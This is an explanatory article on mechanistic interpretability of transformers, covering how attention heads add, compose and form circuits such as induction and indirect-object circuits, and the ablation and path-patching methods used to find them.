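# Do attention heads form circuits together, and does explaining it require a hypernetwork?

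## What do attention heads compute, and what do they share?

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, in most language models, predicts the next token. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation. Its distinctive part is the attention head, which selects information from earlier positions and copies a transformed version of it to the current position. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and the layers run in sequence. The 2017 model had six layers for reading the source sentence and six for producing the translation, with eight heads in each attention layer. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 layers.

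Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study how trained models work internally, often describe groups of attention heads as working together. This can refer to at least three different relations, and distinguishing them requires looking at what a head computes. Most of the vocabulary for describing that computation comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which rewrites the standard transformer equations in an equivalent form that is easier to understand but slower to run.

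### One token through one layer

Take the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", which a good model continues with "Paris". The model first looks up an embedding for each token, a list of $d$ numbers. In the 2017 model $d$ was 512; in large models it can reach the tens of thousands. From here on the model keeps one running vector at each token position, and every later component adds its output to that vector. This is the residual stream. With $x_i$ for the vector at position $i$, one layer does the following:

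$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i + \sum_h \text{head}^h(x)_i, \qquad x_i^{\text{next}} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

The attention heads add their outputs to the residual stream, then a feed-forward layer (FFN) adds its own. The stream only sums these outputs, so each one stays there for all later layers unless a later component adds its negative.

These equations leave out normalisation. Before a block reads the stream, a modern model subtracts the vector's mean $\mu$, divides by its standard deviation $\sigma$, multiplies each entry by a learned number and adds another: $((z-\mu)/\sigma)\odot\gamma+\beta$. The 2017 model did this after each block instead. Some current models, including Llama 2, skip the subtraction and divide by the root mean square (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). Normalisation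 is meant to stabilise training, but the division also affects heads, as discussed below.

Now follow the last token, "in", through a single head. The head has three learned matrices for reading. Applied to the (normalised) stream, they give a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$ for the current position, and a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ and a value $v_j = W_V x_j$ for each position $j$ that the head can look at. These vectors are short, 64 numbers in the 2017 model. The head scores each position by the dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of their length $d_h$:

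$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{j' \le i} e^{s_{ij'}}}$$

The division keeps long vectors from producing huge scores. The second formula is the softmax, which turns scores into positive weights that sum to one. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, so no token can attend to later ones. The weights $A_{ij}$ form the head's attention pattern.

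The head then mixes the values in those proportions, $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, and a fourth matrix, $W_O$, maps the result back to the full width of the stream. If this head gave most of its weight to "Tower", the stream at "in" would contain information about the tower, which later layers could use to predict "Paris".

The feed-forward layer comes after the heads. It multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a non-linear function to each entry (in the 2017 model, $\max(0, \cdot)$) and multiplies the result by a second matrix. It works on each position separately, so heads are the only components that move information between positions. After the last layer, the model normalises once more and multiplies by an unembedding matrix $W_U$ to get one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities.

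### Why the output of a layer is a sum over heads

Vaswani and colleagues present the last step of attention differently. In their account the model joins the results of all heads end to end into one long vector and multiplies it by a single large output matrix. On this description the matrix seems to blend the heads. It does not. Cut the matrix into one block of columns for each head, and the product falls apart into separate terms:

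$$\left[W_O^{1}\; W_O^{2}\; \cdots\right]\begin{bmatrix} r^{1}\\ r^{2}\\ \vdots\end{bmatrix} = W_O^{1} r^{1} + W_O^{2} r^{2} + \cdots$$

For example, two heads might produce one number each, $r^1 = 3$ and $r^2 = -1$, and share an output matrix with columns $(1, 0)$ and $(2, 4)$. Joining the numbers into one vector and multiplying it by the matrix gives $(3\cdot1 - 1\cdot2,\; 3\cdot0 - 1\cdot4) = (1, -4)$. Multiplying each number by its own column gives $(3, 0)$ and $(-2, -4)$, which add up to the same vector, so the joined form differs only in being faster on the hardware.

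Within a standard attention layer, the heads run in parallel, and none of them alters what another writes. Elhage and colleagues call them independent and additive. This description applies only to running the model, because training adjusts all the heads at once to reduce one shared error. A head may show no sign of a certain behaviour because another head already attends to the same token and performs it.

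In two variants of attention, heads share more than they do in the standard design. In grouped-query attention, which *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) calls nearly universal in modern open models, several heads use the same keys and values and differ only in their queries and output blocks. Among the image-and-text models in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025), one has 32 query heads per layer sharing 8 sets of keys and values, and two others have 28 sharing 4. The layer's output is still a sum over heads, since each head has its own attention pattern and its own block of $W_O$. Talking-heads attention goes further. As *Explicit Multi-head Attention for Inter-head Interaction in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, it mixes the attention scores of different heads before and after the softmax, so heads in the same layer exchange information,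 which they don't do in the standard design.

Each logit is also a sum, because $W_U$ multiplies a sum. If one treats the $\sigma$ of the final normalisation as a fixed number, the logit splits into one contribution per head, one per feed-forward layer and one from the original embedding. Ferrando and colleagues use this split to measure how much a component contributes directly to a given token. But $\sigma$ depends on everything in the stream, so a head that writes a very large vector shrinks the contributions of all the others to whatever reads the stream next. Every other step of normalisation is a fixed transformation that one can fold into the neighbouring matrices.

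### Where a head reads and what it moves

The four matrices of a head only ever act in pairs. Substituting the definitions into the formulas above gives

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \quad W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{head}(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \quad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

The first pair is the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends, and the second is the OV circuit, which determines what the head moves from there and writes. (Papers that write vectors as rows, such as Ferrando and colleagues', reverse the order of the factors.) Both products are $d \times d$ matrices, but everything passes through shorter vectors of length $d_h$, so each can use at most $d_h$ dimensions of the stream.

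Elhage and colleagues justify the separation with a thought experiment. Suppose we run the model once, record every attention pattern, and then run it again with those patterns held fixed. If the model has only attention layers and we ignore normalisation, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, so all the remaining non-linearity is in how the attention patterns are computed.

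The separation also limits what one head can do. In one-layer models, Elhage and colleagues found heads that attend to "keep" and raise the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". Such a head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because what it copies from "keep" does not depend on the word it attends from. Two heads could avoid the error if one attended to "keep" only from "in" and raised "mind", while the other attended only from "at" and raised "bay". This would already be a division of labour, and it would only require adding the two heads' outputs.

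### Circuits, ablation and patching

The QK and OV circuits are parts of a single head, but "circuit" on its own usually means something larger, a set of model components and the connections between them that together produce a specified behaviour. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes the model as a graph whose nodes are heads and feed-forward layers, with an edge wherever the output of one node can contribute to the input of another. A circuit is a small part of this graph. Edges can skip over many layers because what a component writes to the residual stream persists there.

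A circuit's size and the parts it includes depend on how the search is done. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) therefore define a circuit as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on a task. They extracted 75 circuits for one copying task from five Pythia models, a family of small open research models, varying only how common the tokens in the prompts were. The circuits had different edges, yet in every model except the smallest, a core common to most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. It is safer, then, to say "a circuit" for a behaviour than "the circuit".

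A component's membership in a task's circuit also doesn't show that it is dedicated to that task. Li and Subramani disabled the components that mattered most for one task and compared the damage with that from disabling the components of other tasks. The average difference was 0.7 percentage points of accuracy under one search method and 5.4 under another. Their circuits are in effect lists of important components, many of them feed-forward layers, with the edges filled in afterwards, so they don't show whether any component uses another's output.

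To find out which components matter, researchers interfere with a running model. In an ablation they remove a component's output, or replace it with an average or resampled value, and see what changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) puts this in one formula. For a set of components $S$, an input $x$ and a performance measure $M$,

$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]})\big)$$

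where $\tilde h_S$ is the replacement. It can be zero, an average over many inputs, or the value from a run on some other input (a resample ablation). The choice is not innocent. Zeros can push the model into states it never reaches in normal use, and *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for this work, comes with the warning that switching the kind of ablation can reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods.

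Activation patching is the same operation with a chosen replacement. *PatchLens* (2026) gives an example with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the model on the first and stores its internal values, then runs it on the second and gets "Rome". The experimenter then runs the Colosseum prompt again, replacing one internal value with the corresponding value from the Eiffel run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", the replacement value carried information that distinguishes the two prompts. Putting a value from the run with the wanted behaviour into the other run tests whether that value is sufficient for the behaviour, and the reverse swap tests whether it is necessary.

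Either way, the new value reaches every later component. Path patching replaces only what one component sends to one particular later component. This is possible because each component's input is a sum of earlier outputs, so an experimenter can swap a single term. Path patching therefore tests more directly whether one head depends on another. Ferrando and colleagues point out that when an experimenter disables a component, later ones sometimes compensate, so all these interventions can make a component look less important than it was.

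### Three relations between heads

All heads in a layer read the same input, because each computes its queries, keys and values from the residual stream before any of them writes to it. Two heads can therefore respond to the same word in the same way without any exchange between them. Heads in different layers share only part of their input, because the layers in between have added to the stream that the later head reads.

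Any two heads can also add to the same residual stream, whether they are in the same layer or different ones. Their contributions at a position can reinforce each other or cancel. They can also avoid overlapping, because each head writes into a subspace of perhaps 64 or 128 dimensions within a much wider stream.

Two heads compose when one reads what the other wrote. In a standard transformer, this can happen only across layers, because all heads in a layer read from the residual stream before any of them writes to it. If an earlier head $a$ writes $W_{OV}^{a} x_k$ at some position, the key that a later head $b$ computes there includes the term $W_K^{b} W_{OV}^{a} x_k$ (leaving out normalisation and the attention weight), so head $a$ can change where head $b$ attends. Heads can also compose through queries and values. Induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the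 text, are the standard example of composition.

Heads in the same layer can have a joint effect greater than the sum of their separate effects. Their outputs add up in the residual stream, but what reads the stream next need not be linear. Suppose two heads write $a$ and $b$, each either 0 or 1, in a direction that a neuron in the following feed-forward layer reads, and the neuron computes $\max(0,\, a + b - 1.5)$. The neuron outputs 0 if only one head writes 1 and 0.5 if both do, even though neither head takes the other's output as input.

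Whether trained models make much use of this is an empirical question. Their heads may cooperate non-additively, meaning that the effect of a group differs from the sum of its members' effects measured one at a time. If they do, the concepts of reading, writing, composition and circuits may be enough to describe it, or we may need to describe the heads of a layer jointly as a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights used by another network.

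## How do heads in different layers form circuits?

Heads in different layers work together by composition. Take two heads, $a$ in an earlier layer and $b$ in a later one, and leave out normalisation, the scaling of scores and every other component. Head $a$ adds the vector

$$u_j = \sum_k A^a_{jk}\, W_{OV}^a\, x_k$$

to the stream at position $j$, so head $b$ reads $x_j + u_j$ there instead of $x_j$. The added vector can enter through head $b$'s queries, keys or values.

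### Queries, keys and values

Putting the sums into the formula for head $b$'s attention score gives four terms:

$$s_{ij} = (x_i+u_i)^{\top} W_{QK}^b\,(x_j+u_j) = \underbrace{x_i^{\top} W_{QK}^b\, x_j}_{\text{without } a} + \underbrace{u_i^{\top} W_{QK}^b\, x_j}_{\text{query}} + \underbrace{x_i^{\top} W_{QK}^b\, u_j}_{\text{key}} + \underbrace{u_i^{\top} W_{QK}^b\, u_j}_{\text{both}}$$

In query composition, head $a$ has written to the position that head $b$ attends from, which changes head $b$'s query. In key composition, head $a$ has written to a position that head $b$ could attend to, which changes the queries that position matches.

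Substituting the definition of $u_j$ into the key term gives $x_i^{\top}\,(W_{QK}^b W_{OV}^a)\,x_k$, weighted by how much head $a$ attended from $j$ to $k$. The product $W_{QK}^b W_{OV}^a$ is a fixed matrix that can be computed from the trained weights without running the model. It compares the tokens at positions $i$ and $k$, even though the score determines whether head $b$ attends to position $j$. For queries, the product is $(W_{OV}^a)^{\top} W_{QK}^b$. If head $a$ writes only in directions that $W_{QK}^b$ maps to zero, the product is zero and the heads do not compose.

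Value composition changes what head $b$ moves. Its output at position $i$ becomes

$$\sum_j A^b_{ij}\, W_{OV}^b\, x_j \;+\; \sum_k (A^b A^a)_{ik}\; W_{OV}^b W_{OV}^a\; x_k$$

The added term has the same form as the output of an ordinary head, with $A^b A^a$ as its attention pattern and $W_{OV}^b W_{OV}^a$ as its OV circuit. Elhage and colleagues call it a virtual attention head. If $a$ and $b$ both attend to the previous token, the virtual head moves information from two tokens back. If one attends to the subject of a clause and the other to the previous clause, the virtual head can attend to the subject of the previous clause. Two layers of 12 heads each have 24 ordinary heads and 144 virtual heads, one for each pair across the layers.

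Once the attention patterns are known, a virtual head is one more term in the sum, and leaving it out does not alter the other terms. Query and key composition cannot be separated like this, because they change the pattern $A^b$ itself. The "both" term multiplies what head $a$ wrote at one position by what it wrote at another, and the softmax makes attention a nonlinear function of the scores. Suppose head $b$ can attend to 100 positions, all with a score of 0, so that each receives 1% of its attention. An earlier head that adds 3 to the score of one position raises its share to 17%. Two earlier heads that each add 3 raise it to 80%. Their contributions to the score add, but the joint gain in attention is two and a half times the sum of the separate gains. A third such head would add only 19 points more, so the departure from additivity can go in either direction.

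To see which heads compose in a trained model, Elhage and colleagues measured the size of these products against the size of their factors. For key composition the measure is

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^b W_{OV}^a \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^b \rVert_F\; \lVert W_{OV}^a \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. They subtracted the value expected for random matrices of the same shapes. In a two-layer model with only attention layers, most pairs of heads scored below random, and the one strong link was key composition between a single first-layer head and several second-layer heads. They later discovered a bug in the library behind this figure. The corrected version kept the main link but showed more composition than the original, including two second-layer heads that also read from a head attending to the last several tokens.

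A high score shows only that head $b$ can read head $a$'s output. To check whether the virtual heads mattered in use, Elhage and colleagues froze the attention patterns and compared the loss with and without the terms in which one head's output passes through another's values. The virtual heads had a small effect in this model, though the researchers speculated that they matter more in larger ones. Because the patterns stayed fixed, the test did not measure query or key composition.

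### The induction circuit on a short sequence

The strong link in the two-layer model belongs to the induction circuit, which completes the pattern "A B … A" with "B". For example, we can treat each word in "Ada Byron met Ada" as one token and put a start marker in front, as many models do. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token into a separate part of the stream. The position of "Byron" then holds both "Byron" and the information that "Ada" came before it.

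In the second layer, the induction head computes its keys from that copied information and its query from the current token. At the final "Ada", the query matches any position whose preceding token was "Ada". Suppose a match scores 5 and every other position scores 0.

| Token | What the previous-token head writes there | Score from the final "Ada" | Attention weight | Weight without the previous-token head |
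|---|---|---|---|---|
| start marker | start marker | 0 | under 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Ada | start marker | 0 | under 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Byron | Ada | 5 | 0.97 | 0.20 |
| met | Byron | 0 | under 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Ada | met | 0 | under 0.01 | 0.20 |

The induction head's OV circuit copies the token the head attends to, which raises the logit of "Byron". The head works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training, because the match depends only on whether two tokens are the same.

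Without the previous-token head, the keys hold nothing about preceding tokens, so all the scores are 0 and the induction head spreads its attention evenly. It promotes "Ada" twice as strongly as "Byron" because "Ada" occurs twice. Without the induction head, the position of "Byron" still holds the information that "Ada" came before, but no head copies "Byron" to the final position. The final position holds only "Ada" and, from the previous-token head, "met", so the model has to predict the next token from general statistics about what follows those words.

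Elhage and colleagues reported this mechanism in 2021. Their induction heads attended to the right places even in a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of English couldn't help. When the heads had no earlier copy to match, they attended to the start marker. The weights also fit the explanation. Matrices that match tokens with themselves, or copy them, should have mostly positive eigenvalues, and both kinds did in all the induction heads.

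Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied how much a model's ability to use its context depends on induction heads. They measured this ability as the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th, and tracked it through the training of 34 models. In models with more than one layer, the difference rose from under 0.15 nats (the unit of loss when logarithms are natural) to about 0.4 within a short window, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. Induction heads formed in the same window. Neither change occurred in one-layer models, where no head can read another's output.

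Two interventions make this more than a coincidence in time. In one, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each head could mix the previous token's key into the current one:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}$$

$\alpha$ is a learned number, and $\sigma$ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. This change makes a previous-token head unnecessary. With it, one-layer models showed the improvement they had lacked, and deeper models showed it earlier in training. In the other intervention, the researchers removed heads from small trained models one at a time. They found that almost all the in-context learning in the small attention-only models came from induction heads.

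They had no such ablations for their full-scale models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, so the evidence there is mostly correlational. They also suggested that the window may instead be when a model first learns to compose heads, with induction only one of the results. A more recent experiment fits either view. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) replaced every head in three Pythia models with its average behaviour over a corpus. Early in training, this left the loss on real text unchanged. The modified and original models began to differ around the onset of induction, which suggests that heads do little that is specific to the context before then.

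Induction heads can also use query composition instead of key composition. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of this in GPT-2, a 2019 model that adds position information to the residual stream. An earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and copies its position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends to the token there.

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

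The induction circuit needs only two heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described a much larger circuit in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. The model's task is to complete a sentence with its indirect object, such as "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Over 100,000 examples, the logit of the correct name was on average 3.56 higher than that of the repeated name, and it was higher in 99.3% of examples.

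The circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. The table lists each head by its layer and its number within that layer, both counted from zero.

| Group | Heads | Attends from → to | What its output does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" → first "John" | Enters the induction heads' keys at "went" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" → first "John" | Tells the S-inhibition heads where the first "John" is, mainly through their values |
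| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" → "went" | Same as the duplicate-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" → second "John" | Enters the name movers' queries and turns them away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" → "Mary" | Raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" → "Mary" | Lowers the logit of "Mary" |
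| Backup name mover | eight heads in layers 9 to 11 | varies | Takes over if the name movers are missing |

All three kinds of composition appear here. Value composition, which hardly mattered in the two-layer model, moves the main information from the second "John" to the end of the sentence.

Wang and colleagues found these connections with path patching, working backwards from the output. For each sentence they made a second version with three unrelated names, none of them repeated. To test whether head $h$ affects a receiver $r$, they ran both versions and stored the results. They then ran the original again with $h$ set to its output from the altered sentence and all other heads held at their original outputs. This gave the input $r$ would have received if only $h$ had changed. In a final run they gave $r$ that input, let everything after it respond, and measured the fall in the logit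 difference. They averaged each test over more than 200 sentence pairs. They counted paths through feed-forward layers as direct, so a connection between two heads may include processing by the feed-forward layers between them.

The researchers identified the name movers and the negative name movers by patching the direct path from each head to the logits. On average, the name movers gave "Mary" 0.59 of their attention. To check that these heads copy names in general, the researchers applied the heads' OV circuits to the names in other sentences. The name appeared among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

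Next they patched the paths into the name movers' queries, and four heads stood out. Patching all four at once moved the name movers' attention from "Mary" towards the first "John". These S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John", but what they write depends on where the first "John" is, so they must get that information from other heads. Patching the paths into their values led to the duplicate-token and induction heads, and searching through the induction heads' keys led to the previous-token heads. The researchers also looked for heads acting through the induction heads' queries, which Olsson and colleagues' GPT-2 mechanism would require, but found no significant effect.

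The S-inhibition heads could steer the name movers away from the name "John" or from the position where "John" first appeared. Wang and colleagues separated the two by replacing the heads' outputs with outputs from sentences where only the names, only the positions, or both had changed. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45 when the position was correct but the name was random, and to −0.99 when the name was correct but the two positions were swapped, which means "John" then had a higher logit than the correct answer. The position therefore matters more, and it seems to be a relative one, because lengthening the opening of the sentence didn't change the result as long as the two occurrences of "John" stayed the same distance apart.

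Most of this position signal comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Changing the position information in their outputs caused at least 88% of the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads, whereas changing only the name caused less than 8%. These induction heads serve a different purpose from the one in "Ada Byron met Ada". They attend to "went", as induction heads normally do, but the circuit uses their output to locate the first "John". Wang and colleagues did not work out how the heads encode that location.

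Across all six combinations of signals, the logit difference is about $2.31p + 0.99t$, with a mean error of 7% of the original value. Here $p$ is 1 for the correct position and −1 for the swapped one, and $t$ is 1, 0 or −1 for the correct name, a random name or the other name. Both signals redirect attention, yet their effects nearly add. Query composition can produce non-additive effects, but one has to measure whether a given circuit has them.

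### How complete is the circuit?

When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average, the remaining heads kept 87% of the original logit difference. They left the feed-forward layers intact in this test, but the model also needs those layers, and it can no longer do the task when all the feed-forward layers after the first are removed.

A circuit can closely match the model's logit difference and still leave out heads that matter. A smaller version without the backup and negative name movers came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, closer than the full circuit, which reached 87% of it. But when the researchers removed all three name movers from the model, it lost only 5% of its logit difference because the backup heads took over, and the smaller circuit cannot explain this. A fuller test is to remove the same heads from the full circuit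 and from the model and check whether their logit differences stay close. They stayed close for random sets of heads and for whole groups. When the researchers searched for the worst case, however, they found sets for which the two differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit is still missing part of how the model does the task.

If the model finds the answer by avoiding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23.4%. A similar sentence about "John" lowered it to 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the increase.

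### The same task with two heads

GPT-2 small learned many things besides this task, so its circuit may be more elaborate than the task requires. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained tiny models on this task alone. Each input consists of a start marker, two different names, a repeat of one of them, and a final marker, where the model must output the name that appeared only once. There are six names, the residual stream has eight dimensions, and the models have no feed-forward layers or normalisation.

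A one-layer model with a single head gave each of the two names a probability of about one half. With two heads in the same layer, and no more parameters than before, the model reached perfect accuracy. Adhikari found that one head writes roughly the sum of the two names' directions, and the other roughly the correct name minus the wrong one. Adding these cancels the wrong name:

$$(\text{correct} + \text{wrong}) + (\text{correct} - \text{wrong}) = 2\cdot\text{correct}$$

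The match is only approximate, since the second head also writes something along the sum. Composition cannot explain the result, because the two heads are in the same layer.

Adhikari also reports that the second head attends to the repeated name and to whichever of the first two names is not repeated. But in a one-layer model, the scores of the first two names depend only on those names and their positions, so for a given pair of names, the ratio between their attention weights is the same whichever one is repeated. Any difference in the averages must come from competition with the third name in the softmax. The head therefore cannot first detect the repetition and then attend based on it.

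A second kind of model had two layers with one head each, which allows composition. Adhikari tested each pathway by subtracting the first head's output from what the second head used for its queries, keys or values. Accuracy fell by about 100% for the queries, 93% for the values and 27% for the keys. These results suggest that the composition mainly involves queries and values, although the paper's abstract describes it as mainly involving queries and keys. The subtraction must also have pushed the model towards the wrong name, because a fall of 100% leaves accuracy at about zero, whereas guessing between the two names would give about 50%. The falls in accuracy therefore measure more than the loss of useful information.

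The two designs solve the same task, one by adding heads and the other by composing them, so good performance can't show which of the two a model uses. For GPT-2 small, the evidence for composition comes from the path-patching results. The tiny models are also a limited guide to larger ones, because every input has the same length and layout, and Adhikari trained them on all 60 possible inputs, leaving no new ones to test them on.

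### Tracing the signals that direct attention

Path patching identifies which heads affect a receiver, but it requires a second set of prompts and many runs, and it usually gives an average over sentences. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, introduced a method called ACC++ that traces a circuit for a single prompt from a single run. It starts from a standard way of splitting a matrix into simple parts, the singular value decomposition. Applied to a head's QK circuit, this gives

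$$W_{QK} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, p_k\, q_k^{\top} \qquad\text{so that}\qquad x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_k (x_i \cdot p_k)\;\sigma_k\;(q_k \cdot x_j)$$

Each pair of directions $p_k$ and $q_k$ is a narrow channel. A score rises when the looking position has a large projection onto $p_k$ and the other position has one onto $q_k$. The stream is a sum of earlier outputs, so one can split the score further into a contribution from each earlier component through each channel. ACC++ ranks these contributions by their estimated effect on the attention weight after the softmax, then removes them in that order until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed contributions are the signals that caused the head to attend there. Repeating this for the heads that sent those signals builds a circuit backwards from the answer.

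The contributions add up exactly to the score before the softmax, so composition and the softmax fully explain a head's attention, given the earlier components' outputs. The accounts of the induction circuit, the indirect-object circuit and the two-layer toy model also use composition, and the one-layer toy model needs only addition. None of these explanations uses a hypernetwork, but this isn't evidence against a hypernetwork reading, because the papers didn't compare that reading with composition.

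The circuits are much smaller than those from an earlier version of the method. For the indirect-object task, the average number of connections fell from 639 to 154 in GPT-2 small and from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma-2 2B, a larger open model. Most signals used only one channel. Franco and colleagues then had a language model write a short description of each signal and tested whether a judging model accepted the description more often for text where the signal was strong than for random text. By this standard, 63% of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in a small Pythia model and 31% in Gemma. The test separates meaningful signals from noise, but a poor description can still pass it.

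Tracing prompts one at a time also revealed a difference that averages had hidden. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clusters according to which name came first. Name mover 9.9 appears in both but receives different signals in each. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly", the indirect object, with a signal automatically described as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6, one of the S-inhibition heads, writes the same signal at the final "to", and the match directs head 9.9's attention to "Kelly". If the indirect object comes first, it is not the second item of a pair, and the circuit relies on more general cues about repeated structure.

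This adds to the original account, in which Wang and colleagues assumed that the name movers' keys hold little information about the task and traced only their queries. The signals on "Kelly" enter through the keys, so in these sentences head 9.9 depends on both query and key composition. Franco and colleagues also found that a multilingual model used the same heads in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, but some of the signals between those heads were specific to one language.

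ACC++ still has limitations. Its threshold comes from a rule of thumb. It selects signals by whether they change a head's attention, which may not change the model's answer, although removing sets of the selected signals often did affect task performance. It also doesn't trace signals back through feed-forward layers, so if one of these layers wrote a signal, ACC++ doesn't identify which heads' outputs caused the layer to write it.

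## How can heads in the same layer work together without seeing each other's output?

Heads in the same layer can divide up a task because training adjusts them jointly and later components read only the sum of what they write. They can't compose, since they all read the residual stream before any of them writes to it. *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) also points out that nothing in the standard design guarantees that they will behave differently from one another.

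### Shared input and shared training

Heads that read the same vectors often have similar attention patterns. Suppose two heads in the same layer both attend to a question mark whenever the text contains one. Their attention to question marks is correlated across texts because they share an input, not because they communicate. Removing the first head's output leaves the second head's pattern on the same text unchanged, whereas deleting the question mark changes both patterns. Correlated patterns are also poor evidence of cooperation, since heads can copy unrelated information from the same token, or produce an answer together while attending to different tokens.

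Heads in a layer do affect each other during training. In the simplest case, two heads write single numbers $a$ and $b$, which should add up to 1. The squared error and its derivatives are

$$L = (1-a-b)^2, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = -2\,(1-a-b)$$

The correction to $a$ depends on $b$, and vice versa. Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves both numbers by the same amount at each step. If both start at 0, they end at 0.5 each. If they start at 0 and 0.8, they end at 0.1 and 0.9. Any other pair that sums to 1, such as 3 and −2, also gives zero error. The trained heads don't exchange information when they run, but their weights fit together because they were trained together.

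Vaswani and colleagues used several heads because a single head averages over everything it attends to, blending information from different positions that several heads can keep apart. Each of their eight heads was an eighth of the full width, so together they needed about as much computation as one full-width head.

### Three mappings from two heads

A skip-trigram is a pattern of the form "A … B → X", meaning that if A occurred earlier and the current token is B, the next token is X. Two examples are "keep … in → mind" and "keep … at → bay", the phrases that a single head confuses. *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, a set of informal notes from the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic, introduced the term "OV-incoherent" for such cases, where several different tokens attend back to the same token and the right output depends on which of them is attending.

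Two heads can handle three mappings, although one head per mapping would also work. For example, the mappings could be A … B → X, A … C → Y and A … D → Z. Head 1 attends to A from B and D, and head 2 attends to A from C and D. From any other token, each head attends to a start marker and writes nothing. The table shows what the heads add to the logits of X, Y and Z, and the probabilities if these were the only possible answers.

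| Current token | Head 1 | Head 2 | Sum | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | (4, −4, 2) | nothing | (4, −4, 2) | X: 88% |
| C | nothing | (−4, 4, 2) | (−4, 4, 2) | Y: 88% |
| D | (4, −4, 2) | (−4, 4, 2) | (0, 0, 4) | Z: 96% |

At D, the two heads cancel on X and Y and reinforce each other on Z. If we remove head 2, the model predicts X, and the probability of Z falls to 12%. With neither head, it is 33%. Each head alone makes the right answer, Z, less likely, but together they make it almost certain. Their contributions to the logits still add exactly, and the reversal appears only when the softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

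Anthropic trained small one-layer models on sequences of random tokens in which certain skip-trigrams occurred more often than chance. When the data contained more incompatible skip-trigrams than the model had heads, the model spread each one over at least two heads. The team called this attention head superposition, after superposition in neurons, where a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. Here the overlapping items are "attentional features", relationships between pairs of tokens that correspond to linear combinations of heads. The team warned that studying one head alone could be misleading. In the example above, someone who studied only head 1 would conclude that it implements "A … D → X".

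### Is it superposition?

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) improves on the team's explanation of its example from two months earlier. It describes how two heads can represent many OV-incoherent skip-trigrams without error. Suppose the mappings are 0 … 1 → 4 and 0 … 2 → 5. The first head attends to the current token, so its OV circuit has the information it lacked before and can raise the logit of that token's completion. The second head attends to 0 if the text contains one, and then writes nothing. If there is no 0, it attends to the current token and writes the negative of the first head's output.

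| Text | First head | Second head | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 … 1 | raises 4 | writes nothing | predicts 4 |
| 0 … 2 | raises 5 | writes nothing | predicts 5 |
| 1, no earlier 0 | raises 4 | lowers 4 | no preference |
| 2, no earlier 0 | raises 5 | lowers 5 | no preference |

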